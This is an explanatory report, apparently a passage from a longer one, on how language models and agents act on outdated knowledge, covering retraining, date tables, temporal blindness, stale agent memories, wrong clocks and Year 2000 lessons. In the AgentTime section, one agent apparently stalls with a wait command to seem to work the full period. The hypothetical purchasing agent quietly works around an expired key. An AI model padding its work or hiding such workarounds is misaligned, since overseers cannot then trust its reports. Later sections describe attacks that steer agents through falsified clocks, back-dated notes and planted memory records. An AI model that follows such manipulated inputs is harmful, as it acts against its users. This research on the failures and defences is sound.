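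### Further training or a new model

Further training on recent text can update many facts at once, including some that nobody has listed. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight for each token of text. For a model with 8 billion weights, training on 10 billion new tokens takes

6 × 8 billion × 10 billion = 4.8 × 10²⁰ calculations.

Training the same model from the beginning on 15 trillion tokens takes 1,500 times as many. An update takes more work than this comparison suggests, because the developer also has to collect the text, repeat some of the post-training and test the result.

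Training on new text alone can make a model lose older knowledge and skills, because it changes the weights that store them. Developers can reduce this loss by mixing in older text. Adding as much old text as new doubles the computation and reinforces some outdated facts. The model should still retain some of these as facts about the past, such as that Francis was pope in 2024.

Fine-tuning on questions and answers is cheaper but adds less knowledge. Zhao and colleagues used only questions that Llama 2 could already sometimes answer, because training a model on answers it doesn't know can teach it to make things up. Fine-tuning for 2010 raised the score on that year's answers to up to 2.8 times the original, so the method can steer a model towards an old period as easily as a recent one.

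Further training can also help with assumptions that a search would miss. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where to go on safari next month. A drought has driven the animals away from a popular reserve. An agent might check that the reserve is open and recommend it, whereas a model that had learned about the drought in training could take it into account. The model would still need to search for events after its new cutoff.

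Most companies that use a commercial model can't retrain it, so they wait for a new one. Claude Opus 4.7 has a reliable cutoff of January 2026, and Willison found that Anthropic had dropped the sentence about Trump from the model's prompt. Anthropic had also removed some instructions about style, presumably because the new model no longer needed them.

Replacing a model can also break a system that depends on the old model's behavior. Amani and colleagues gave the search instructions written for OpenAI's o4-mini to the newer GPT-5.3-chat. On the same 1,000 prompts, o4-mini searched for 634 and GPT-5.3-chat for 169. A company that switched models without changing its instructions could get more answers from memory, even though the new model's training data is more recent. It would also have to retrain any drift probe, because the probe reads the old model's activations.

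### Values with validity dates

For values that change on known dates, a company can avoid relying on the model's memory. It can store each value in a table with the first and last day on which it applies, and ordinary code can select the right one. For the UK's main minimum wage, the table might contain these rows:

| Hourly rate | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| £11.44 | 1 April 2024 | 31 March 2025 |
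| £12.21 | 1 April 2025 | 31 March 2026 |

This is a written form of the function a(q, t). To prepare a payslip for work on day d, the program chooses the row for which

first day ≤ d ≤ last day.

The model can draft the letter that goes with the payslip, but the code inserts the rate. No row matches work done on 10 April 2026, so the program should stop and prompt for the new rate. If someone had left the last day for the £12.21 rate blank, the program would have kept using that rate without warning.

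Code can check the table too. When Hossain and colleagues built their dataset of office-holders, they accepted a change only if the new tenure began when the previous one ended. The same check would find gaps and overlaps in a list of wage rates. It can't detect a wrong amount, so someone still has to compare each new row with an official source.

Ahmed and colleagues recommend that retrieval systems record when a document took effect, when it stopped applying and what replaced it. Code can then compare the dates and exclude expired documents, which would help small models that often get the comparison wrong. Rules with transitional provisions need more than one date.

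If lookups are left to the model, it may write a wage from memory instead of consulting the table, just as it may fail to search. A program can reduce this risk by requiring a lookup for every wage or by checking the amounts in the finished text against the table.

### Which assumptions each repair reaches

A date table works for values that someone has identified in advance, and search works for facts that the user or the model flags as uncertain. Only further training or a new model can update assumptions that nobody has noticed, and only up to the new cutoff.

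| Repair | Assumptions it can correct | What can stay outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the prompt | Today's date, and the choice between old and new facts the model knows | Anything that changed after training |
| Search | Facts that the model looks up in a source that still applies | Assumptions behind an answer that the model doesn't check |
| Weight editing | Single facts that someone has listed | Many of their consequences |
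| Further training or a new model | Stated and unstated assumptions on many subjects | Changes after the new cutoff, and newer facts that are rare in the training text |
| Table with validity dates | Prices, rates, rules and office-holders that someone maintains | Anything missing from the table |

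## Agents that ignore elapsed time

A date in the prompt gives a model the current day, but not how long ago earlier messages in the conversation arrived. This matters most for agents, because people return to the same conversation for weeks while its bookings, notes and search results age.

Programs usually send a model a conversation as a list of messages. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes the interface to Claude as stateless, so a program normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. In the guide's examples, every message has a role (user or assistant) and content, but no timestamp.

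Suppose an agent looks up a train and finds three seats left, and the user replies, "Book two of them." If nothing in the prompt marks the time, the model receives exactly the same text x whether the reply comes after a minute or a month. It calculates the probabilities of its next word from that text alone, so

p(next word | x, after a minute) = p(next word | x, after a month).

The model may or may not check the seats again, but it can't base that choice on the delay. The order of the messages doesn't help, because a word's position in a text doesn't measure time, as *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) points out.

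Temporal blindness is the failure to account for the real time that passes between messages. A program can add a timestamp to each message, but models often make little use of these timestamps.

### Deciding whether to look again

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, October 2025) gave the problem its name and introduced TicToc, a collection of 1,864 conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a related question. The agent can answer from the earlier result or look again. The 76 scenarios range from facts that hardly ever change, such as airport codes, to ones that change within seconds, such as orders on a stock exchange.

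The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. The gaps were about three seconds, three minutes and three hours for the fastest-changing subjects, and about three minutes, three days and three months for the slowest. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should look again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges had a clear preference.

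They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on the two kinds of case:

score = ½ × (share of "look again" cases where it looked again + share of "answer now" cases where it answered at once).

A model that always looks things up again scores 50%, as does one that never does or one that chooses at random. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored slightly above 55%. When every message began with the time, no model reached 65%. Most models then looked things up more often, both when they needed to and when they didn't.

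The researchers could read the Qwen3 models' reasoning, which mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. Models may instead have judged a result's age by the length of the conversation. They looked things up more often in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar time gaps. A model that works this way could repeat a search after a dozen quick messages but not after three days of silence.

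Stating the elapsed time directly, as in "2 minutes passed", improved only a few models' scores, by 4% at most. A general reminder to be aware of the time also did little. A longer prompt with worked examples, including one about when to recheck a plant's soil moisture, clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but not most of the others.

Training worked better. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to give the better of two responses. They trained five small open models on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26, and all five improved greatly. They didn't have the computing power to try this on models with more than 8 billion weights.

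The comparison slightly favors people over the models, because the judges had instructions to pay special attention to the elapsed time, which the survey displayed, while the models received only timestamps in the main test. The gains of o3 and o4-mini suggest that the lack of such instructions explains some of the difference. All 18 models also date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

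### Preparing for an appointment that has passed

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on conversations that a user resumes after a long break. In one, the user arranges on 1 March to have a health check on 6 May. The agent's stored notes list what to prepare and include the user's plan to rest "tonight" and try again "tomorrow". On 5 June the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The date of the health check has passed, but the notes don't show whether the user went.

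This is a kind of clock-forward test. The researchers kept the conversation and the request for advice the same and moved a simulated clock from before the appointment to 30 or 120 days after it. They collected 940 responses from five models and supplied the time in five ways:

- The agent had a clock tool but no date in the question.
- The question included the current date.
- The researchers inserted a clock reading before the agent answered.
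- They inserted a note that gave both dates and stated whether the appointment date had passed.
- The user asked for advice as of a named date.

Four of the models show their reasoning. These four checked the clock in 157 of 168 responses when the question had no date, and in 30 of 168 when the question included the date. They could compare dates, since they answered 279 of 280 simple questions about dates correctly.

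Their advice was much worse. The researchers examined 346 of these models' responses from after the appointment, when the models had the current date but no note comparing it with the appointment date. The reasoning in 342 responses mentioned that the appointment date had passed, but in 116 of those the answer still treated the appointment as upcoming. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned that 6 May was a month ago, then advised the user to write down the time of the check-up, verify the details and go to bed early to try again the next day.

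The table shows how many of each model's responses treated the appointment as upcoming after it had passed. The last two columns cover more types of appointment than the first two, so the shares are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Clock tool only | Date in question | Clock reading inserted | Note comparing the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 27 of 38 | 0 of 37 |
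| Qwen3.5-397B | 22 of 26 | 17 of 27 | 21 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| hy3 | 5 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 25 of 26 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 |

Qwen3-VL-Plus never checked the clock after the appointment, and supplying the date removed nearly all its errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually did check, so supplying the date reduced its errors only from 21 to 19 in 25 matched pairs of responses. The note comparing the dates cut errors across all five models from 73 to 0 in 123 matched pairs.

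With an inserted clock reading, the number of errors rose from 18 of 93 after a 30-day absence to 30 of 93 after a 120-day absence. With the clock tool alone, the number of errors hardly changed.

Such a result can quickly go out of date, as the two DeepSeek models show. In 58 of 87 responses, V4-Flash noted that the date had passed but still treated the appointment as upcoming. Its successor, V4.1-Flash, did this in none of its 84 responses. In the health-check case, V4.1-Flash dropped the old plan and asked which upcoming event the user wanted to prepare for. The study doesn't explain what DeepSeek changed.

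As a side effect of the note comparing the dates, 102 of the 189 responses that followed it contained words associated with a completed event, although the agent had no evidence that the check-up had taken place. The count came from a keyword search that also caught cautious phrasing, so fewer than 102 responses may have made the assumption outright. If the user missed the check-up, an agent that assumes they went is unlikely to suggest the new booking they need.

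### How much of the comparison to supply

Ordinary code can produce such a note. For an appointment on day d and a current date t, a program can choose the status as follows:

- t < d: upcoming
- t = d: today
- t > d and no recorded outcome: date passed, outcome unknown

The program then writes the status beside the appointment each time it calls the model. The words "outcome unknown" might also make the model less likely to respond as if the user attended, but the researchers' note didn't include them, so their effect is untested.

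Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple checks of whether something has expired. They trained a small model to choose actions such as refreshing stored data that had become too old. It chose correctly 98.9% of the time when the prompt included the time, compared with 55.1% for a model that was trained to use the time but then not given it. Even at 98.9%, the model makes about one mistake in 90 decisions, while a line of code makes the same comparison correctly every time.

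Stating the time doesn't always help as much as it did with the appointments. *Before You Continue* (2026) tested 13 models on requests that break a time limit mentioned earlier in the conversation. In one case, a patient is due to have a tooth removed under sedation at 11:30, and the assistant has explained that the patient must not drink anything in the two hours before arrival. At 10:05 the patient asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, recommended steady sips, even though the cutoff for drinking had already passed.

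On average, the models recognised 30.5% of such violations and changed their advice. Claude Opus 5 recognised 84.9%, and no other model reached 50%. It also had the highest false alarm rate, at 7%, so part of its lead may come from warning more readily.

The models could do the arithmetic, answering 92.4% of direct questions about elapsed or remaining time correctly. In a separate set of 33 scenarios, the researchers gave each model both the direct question and the ordinary request. The models still missed the violation in 62.1% of the cases where they calculated the time correctly. When the system prompt stated the elapsed time, the models caught 131 of the 286 violations they had previously missed, or 46%. In a larger set of matched cases, they caught only 20%.

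The notes in these experiments probably had different effects because they left the model with different amounts to infer. The note about the appointment stated the conclusion that the date had passed. The dental patient's assistant had to connect the elapsed time with a rule about drinking and then with a question about sips. In TicToc, the model also had to judge how quickly the information changes. By contrast, the remaining time can bear directly on a decision. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents negotiated a job offer against a deadline, and stating the remaining time at every turn multiplied their odds of accepting an offer by more than six.

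Computed time comparisons work well for appointments, deadlines and waiting periods, because a program can store an exact limit for each. They are harder to use for a search result about hotel rooms, because nobody knows when the last room will be booked. Someone also has to record the limit, and a rule that a user mentions in passing may never be entered into the program.

In matched cases from *Before You Continue*, models recognised 36.1% of violations when every message had a timestamp, compared with 18.6% when they had only the current time and the time of the earlier event. As far as the researchers know, widely used chat products don't timestamp each message. When the conversation contained no times, the models asked about timing in only 3.7% of the cases where it could matter.

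These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users receive unsafe advice. The researchers wrote the scenarios and selected many of them to separate stronger models from weaker ones. Real conversations usually lack the timestamps that helped the models here, but people may mention the time without being asked.

### Possible causes

Su and colleagues suggest three reasons for the outdated advice about appointments. The first is that the agent reads words such as "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as relative to the day of the new question. This fits the health-check answer, which repeated the March plan almost word for word. The researchers also cite the rise in errors between 30 and 120 days, but this is weak evidence, because "tonight" can be misread just as easily after one month as after four. Replacing the relative words with dates would test the explanation directly.

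They also suggest that models trained to be helpful use the most concrete material available, in this case a ready-made checklist. If so, this tendency is easy to overcome, since the note comparing the dates eliminated the error even though the checklist was still in the prompt.

The third possible explanation is that models check the clock as a routine step with little connection to the rest of the answer. This fits poorly with the evidence, because the models' reasoning used the date correctly in almost every case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also made the error in 27 of 38 responses when the researchers inserted the clock reading themselves. More often, the final advice didn't follow from the reasoning, and the study didn't examine the models' internal calculations to find out why.

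A gap in training could explain all of this. Das (2026), in *TIME*, notes that existing text contains few examples of a change in time prompting a model to reconsider its assumptions. Das trained Qwen3 models on timestamped conversations, in which some entries contained only a time to represent silence. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on 77 test scenarios rose from 37.4 to 64.8 out of 100. However, Das developed the test alongside the training method, and another language model graded the answers.

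The improvement in TicToc after training also supports this, as does the difference between the two DeepSeek models, if that difference came from training. None of this shows that the models would do as well in real conversations. The appointment study used invented conversations in Chinese, all with nearly the same question, and relied mainly on automated graders. Its notes also contained an old plan that could be mistaken for an answer to that question. A user who returned after a month with a different request might not trigger the error.

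### How long an agent has been working

Agents also have trouble measuring how long their own work takes. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It'll Take Another Year* covers the OpenAI chief executive's response to a video in which a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a one-mile run. Willison pointed out in April 2026 that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people realised, so the video provides little evidence about OpenAI's best models.

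In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three current agents on 222 tasks, from science questions to programming and research projects. They asked the agents, which could check a clock, to work on each task for the whole of a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. The table shows how often each agent stopped within 5% of the requested time, and how much longer it worked on the same task when asked to work 16 times as long.

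| Agent | Stopped on time | Increase in working time for a 16-fold request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, so it overran when asked for a short run and stopped early when asked for a long one. Most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Astra remained when the researchers ran each model in the other's software, so it came mainly from the models.

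An agent can stop on time without having worked for the whole period. In 14 of 49 on-time runs examined, all on practical tasks rather than answering questions, Astra appeared to finish and then ran a command that made it wait until the period was over. Extra work also brought little benefit on many tasks. The longest period produced a better score than the shortest on only about a quarter of them.

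The agents were poor at predicting how long a task would take when they had no set period. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but the median task took 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

The models estimated a task's duration much better after finishing it, as long as they could see clues such as timestamps in a program's output. On 23 finished tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 with these clues and 5.38 without them. Without clues, the factor for Fable 5.1 and Astra was about 2.6. Short science questions, which leave few traces of how long the model spent thinking, accounted for most of the error for Sol and Astra.

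Agents may estimate time partly from the amount of visible activity. In a preliminary study, the correlation between the number of visible events in an agent's record and the running time was 0.91 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and 0.52 in OpenAI's Codex. An estimate based on activity would fail when a single step takes an hour.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that agents could learn from timestamped records in their training data how long typical steps take, and that Astra's control may come from training that rewarded following instructions about time. They tested neither idea. Each agent attempted each task only once per requested period, with one wording of the instruction, so the overall differences between agents are more reliable than the result for any single task.

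## Agent memories and instructions that go out of date

An agent that knows today's date can still act on a price limit or a name that went out of date months ago. It keeps such details in four places:

- the model's weights, which hold what the model learned in training
- standing instructions, which the operator writes once and the program sends with every task
- stored memory, the notes an agent writes and retrieves later
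- saved tool results, such as price lists and login keys from earlier steps

Switching an agent to a newer model replaces its weights but leaves its stored memories and instructions unchanged. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), designers have to decide when stored information becomes authoritative and how someone can later revise or revoke it.

### A purchasing agent after 18 months

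In a hypothetical example, a company starts an agent on 1 June 2025 to buy office equipment. On 1 December 2026, an employee asks it for ten laptops.

The standing instructions set a limit of $900 per laptop, but the 16-inch model that staff need now costs $1,050. If every laptop in the catalogue costs more than $900, the agent reports that it can't find one, and somebody notices. If a weaker 14-inch model costs $880, the agent orders ten of those, and no program reports an error because the order follows the instructions.

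The agent's stored memory names Dana Ruiz as the person who approves orders above $5,000, but Ruiz left in March. If the company closed her account, the request bounces. If her mail goes to a mailbox nobody reads, the order waits without warning. If the approval system treats three days of silence as consent, the order goes through without approval.

The model learned from its training data that office computers are exempt from a tax, but the government has since repealed the exemption. The agent therefore leaves the tax out of the total. If the supplier's invoice includes the tax, the accounting software flags the difference. If the company has to declare the tax itself, the error may go unnoticed until an audit.

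The agent also saved an access key from its first login to the supplier's website. The key expired yesterday, so the supplier's server rejects the order. Of the four outdated items, only the key has an expiry date that another computer enforces. But this failure can still go unnoticed if the agent works around it, for example by preparing the order from a price list it saved weeks ago.

Saved results can also go out of date within seconds. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on security flaws in agents, deals with changes that happen after an agent checks something but before it acts on the result. One remedy is to check again immediately before acting.

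The expired key is the easiest fault to notice, but renewing it lets the agent place orders under the old ceiling again. Raising the ceiling to $1,100 may not be enough either, because the agent might have saved the note "The 16-inch model is over budget" when the ceiling was $900. A search of its memory for "$900" wouldn't find that note.

In March 2026, Amazon said that one of several recent outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an old internal wiki. The company blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread and said the cause was unrelated to AI. According to a Financial Times report described by Fortune (2026), an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but Amazon removed the reference before a meeting about them. No public report appears to describe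 a serious loss caused by a long-running agent's own outdated memory.

### Remarks that invalidate a memory without saying so

The purchasing agent might have seen an invitation to Ruiz's farewell party, which wouldn't mention approvals but would show that the note about her was out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether models draw such conclusions. It contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier memory without saying so. Language models wrote the conversations, human experts checked them, and the researchers placed them among unrelated conversations totaling up to 150,000 tokens.

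In direct invalidation, a later remark concerns the same fact as an earlier one. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In propagated invalidation, a change in one fact undermines another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later asks how to recover from a broken leg, so the assistant should stop suggesting the bicycle. In a harder case, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that dry heat has driven indoors and into a boot. The model is supposed to infer that the user has moved, although the user could also be on holiday.

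The researchers asked three kinds of question about each scenario. For the cyclist, these were:

- **Status:** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise:** Since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Ordinary request:** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table shows how often six of the systems answered correctly. Each cell gives the score for direct invalidation, then for propagated invalidation.

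| System | Status | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
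| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the nine models tested without a memory system. It usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it, but often accepted the same fact when the question was worded as if it were still true.

LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the false-premise questions, but 99% of the answers to those questions were still wrong. The problem began when the new remark arrived. LightMem's three closest matches included the old memory in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

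When a remark arrives, CUPMem, the researchers' own system, decides which older memories to keep, retire, replace or mark as uncertain. It also looks for affected memories on other subjects. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. CUPMem's high overall score comes from the false-premise questions. Without them, it would average 64% and Gemini 72%.

The scenarios are simpler than real life because each contains only one change. In real life, a broken leg heals, so the memory about cycling may become valid again. The models tested date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

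### Old and new facts side by side

Models can also choose an old fact even when the memory plainly states the new one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues studied this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (October 2026), using numbered statements and telling the models that a higher number replaces a lower one. One statement credited *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais and a later one credited it to Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer was Kyd.

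Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly when each question came with the newest statement and three unrelated ones. When the obsolete statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 errors gave the obsolete answer.

Increasing the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of 100 questions from 45% to 32%, even though the newest statement was present every time.

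Beaumarchais did write the play, so the models may have preferred the old answer because they learned it in training. Using invented names would have separated the effect of training from the effect of an old memory entry. The study also covers only two fairly small models from one family.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses 892 real facts that had changed, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's move from the Bora-Hansgrohe team to TotalEnergies. The memory entries for both teams mention Sagan, so their similarity to a question about his current team gives no basis for ranking one above the other. In the main test, a search that ranked memories by similarity put an outdated entry first for 53% of questions.

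Sorting the two closest matches by date put the current entry first for 93% of questions, up from 46%. But the old entry usually remained among the results, and one of the two models that read them gave worse answers after the sorting.

Keeping only the newest entry for each fact avoids this problem, but the program has to recognise when two entries concern the same fact. Exact name matching put the current entry first 97% of the time when every entry used the full name, but only 17% of the time when later entries used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Approximate matching reached 71%.

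An agent can perform worse with outdated memories than with no memory. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated a change that made earlier lessons wrong. After the change, a program that kept every memory active succeeded 21% of the time, while one without memory succeeded 31% of the time. A program that moved contradicted memories to an archive succeeded 95% of the time. The programs made decisions by fixed rules, so these percentages don't predict how a language model would perform. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tested actual agents and traced 16 of 25 mistaken recommendations by the best agent to outdated memories that it had not discarded.

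### Tracking which memories depend on which

If an agent has already drawn conclusions from a memory, correcting that memory leaves the conclusions in place. In October 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, proposed recording which memories depend on which. In the purchasing example, the chain would be:

$900 ceiling → "The 16-inch model is over budget" → decision to order the 14-inch model

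When the new laptop ceiling of $1,100 arrives, PACMI marks the old ceiling as superseded and the conclusion based on it as needing verification. It keeps the decision that relied on that conclusion only as a historical record. A note about monitors stays active because it doesn't depend on the laptop ceiling. The method resembles truth maintenance systems from the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason failed.

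The researchers tested PACMI with 300 questions about 100 invented cases. It made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Not counting calls to write the answers, PACMI called a language model 400 times and the alternative did so 100 times, so PACMI avoided one error for roughly every 12 extra calls.

Most of the gain came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Without this step, accuracy dropped from 99% to 83%. Without dependency tracking, errors rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had six earlier memories, and the answering model nearly always received the new information anyway. Dependency tracking might matter more in a memory with thousands of entries.

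The researchers also supplied the dependencies by hand. A real agent would have to record them as it reached each conclusion or work them out later, and errors in that step could leave outdated conclusions active or retire valid ones.

PACMI keeps superseded entries so that it can answer questions about the past. Another method, which rewrote old memories in place, answered 42% of historical questions correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI. An auditor who asks in 2027 why the company bought 14-inch laptops needs to see the old ceiling. Keeping old entries also lets an operator undo a mistaken replacement or restore a fact that becomes true again.

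Old entries kept in an archive can reappear in answers. Murshed found that the memory system Graphiti marked replaced facts as invalid, but its default search did not use those marks. An archive is therefore safe only if ordinary searches exclude it.

### Errors that return through memory

Agents can preserve a mistake by learning from their own past work. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent retrieves a faulty record as an example, makes a similar error and stores the result as a new record.

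Deleting a mistaken note may not stop an agent from repeating the mistake. Suppose a note that the 16-inch model is over budget leads a purchasing agent to order 14-inch laptops for a year. Even after someone deletes the note, the agent could conclude from its order history that the company prefers 14-inch laptops. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this "error reproduction". It reports associations between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it.

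They propose keeping the records of what happened and discarding the lessons drawn from them. For each task, the agent can write new guidance from the records and delete it afterwards. This method had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and test. It wouldn't fully protect the purchasing agent, because the misleading order history would remain.

Repeated rewriting can damage a memory even when no fact has changed. In an experiment in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles without any memory. It then revised its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

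Newer models that managed their own memory also improved and then declined. Over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than without memory.

One cause was that rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. Rewriting can remove a date in the same way. If an agent shortens "In June 2025, Northgate was the cheapest supplier" to "Northgate is the cheapest supplier", nothing in the note shows that it might be out of date.

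Such errors can be hard to spot because the agent can cite a record for them. *MemDoctor* (2026) inserted distorted records into an agent's memory, and 80% were still there at the end of the conversation. The agent quoted the distorted record in 97% of the resulting wrong answers.

### Many copies with the same belief

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they can all be wrong about the same fact. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is out of date on a certain rule, and 1,000 agents rely on that rule. If their errors were independent, about 20 agents would be wrong. If all the agents use the same model and none looks up the rule, there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 are wrong and a 98% chance that none is. The average number of wrong agents is 20 in both cases, but the company could cope with 20 faulty orders more easily than with 1,000.

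Shared beliefs also make it less useful for agents to check each other's work. If three agents with independent errors vote on the rule, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%. If they share the same belief, the probability remains 2%. Real agents fall somewhere in between, because their instructions, memories and search results differ. Using models from several companies may help less than expected, since their training data overlaps. In the study of library versions, for example, ten models mostly gave the same version number for the requests library.

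In one documented case of a shared error in ordinary software, a wrong date spread among Telstra's time servers. There appear to be no public reports of many AI agents failing together because of a shared outdated belief, so for agents this risk is still theoretical.

### Wrong and falsified clocks

Agents usually get the date from a computer's clock, which can be wrong. On 19 November 2012, the time given by public time servers at the US Naval Observatory jumped back 12 years. Microsoft's *PSA* reported that clocks had gone back to November 2000 in some networks running Active Directory, the company's system for managing users and computers. It recommended limiting how large a time change Active Directory servers would accept.

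Attackers can falsify clocks too. *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time* (2020) reports that every type of time-setting software it examined was vulnerable at startup.

A clock that jumps back to 2000 would probably stop an agent quickly, because security certificates also have a start date and would appear not to be valid yet. An error caused by a clock that runs ahead can be harder to notice. Suppose the purchasing agent's clock is a year fast for one afternoon in June 2026, and the agent records the $900 ceiling with a date in June 2027. Someone corrects the clock, and in September 2026 the company raises the ceiling to $1,100. A memory system that uses the entry with the latest date will keep returning $900, even after June 2027, until someone corrects the false date or the agent stores a ceiling with a later date.

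In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested how false dates affect four small Qwen3 models. In one scenario, a current calendar entry placed a meeting in Room B, while an old note placed it in Room A. The largest model, with 8 billion weights, never followed a plain outdated note. At the strongest setting, which made the note look newer than the current entry, it followed the note every time. Dating the note just one day after the current entry sharply increased how often the models followed it, although the larger models could read the dates correctly. Labelling the old text as a note removed this increase. The models received all the information as fixed text, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would check the calendar again.

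According to *The Date You Didn't Set*, someone who controlled only the clock could also make Llama-3.2-3B less accurate by setting a date before 1970. The researchers found no significant loss of accuracy in four models from other families. Anyone who can change the clock can also usually do more direct damage.

There appear to be no public reports of an AI agent causing harm because of a wrong clock. A simple precaution is to compare each new clock reading with the date of the last stored entry and stop the agent if time has gone backwards or jumped too far ahead. If the clock had run fast unnoticed, this check would stop the agent when the clock returned to normal, and someone could then look for the entries with false dates.

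## What the Year 2000 repairs teach about models

Finding the outdated assumptions in every model, prompt and memory a company uses would be a large job. Organisations did something similar in the late 1990s, when they searched most of their important software for two-digit years.

### A procedure with a fixed deadline

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide from the General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, told federal agencies to work in roughly this order:

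1. List every system, with its owner, the systems it exchanges data with, and whether its source code (the version that programmers can read and edit) still exists.
2. Rank the systems by how much harm a failure would do and when it would probably begin.
3. Convert, replace or retire them, and build filters for dates that arrive from systems nobody has repaired yet.
4. Test each program alone, then together with others, and finally with real data.
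5. Plan how to continue essential work if a system fails, or if a partner sends wrong data or none.

The first step was hard because, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), many companies and agencies found that their lists of systems were inaccurate or didn't exist. The failure date in the second step varied by program. A program that scheduled payments on five-year loans would have had to handle dates in 2000 starting in 1995.

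GAO expected testing to take over a year and more than half of the budget, partly because repairs can introduce new faults. On the evening of 31 December 1999, a Year 2000 patch crashed the computers that processed data from five American spy satellites. A repair at the US tax agency led to mistaken threats against 1,000 taxpayers, according to an incident index from SRI, a research institute. Most suppliers of ready-made software kept their source code secret, so GAO advised agencies to study the warranties as well as test the products.

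The estimated federal cost of the repairs rose from $2.3 billion, an early figure given in GAO's 1999 testimony *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, to more than $8 billion. The Commerce Department estimated the total for American government and business at about $100 billion, while Gartner's estimate was $150 billion to $225 billion. The estimates used different methods, and some of the money paid for equipment that organisations would have bought later anyway.

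Hundreds of faults appeared in early 2000, including late Medicare payments and double charges on credit cards. The Senate committee reported on 29 February that organisations had corrected most of them quickly and that none had caused serious disruption. The hospital in Sheffield discovered its screening errors almost three months later.

### How the law encouraged companies to share

A company that had tested a product for Year 2000 bugs could save others the work by sharing its results, but it could be sued if they turned out to be wrong. Congress addressed this risk in the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, which became law on 19 October 1998, just over 14 months before the rollover.

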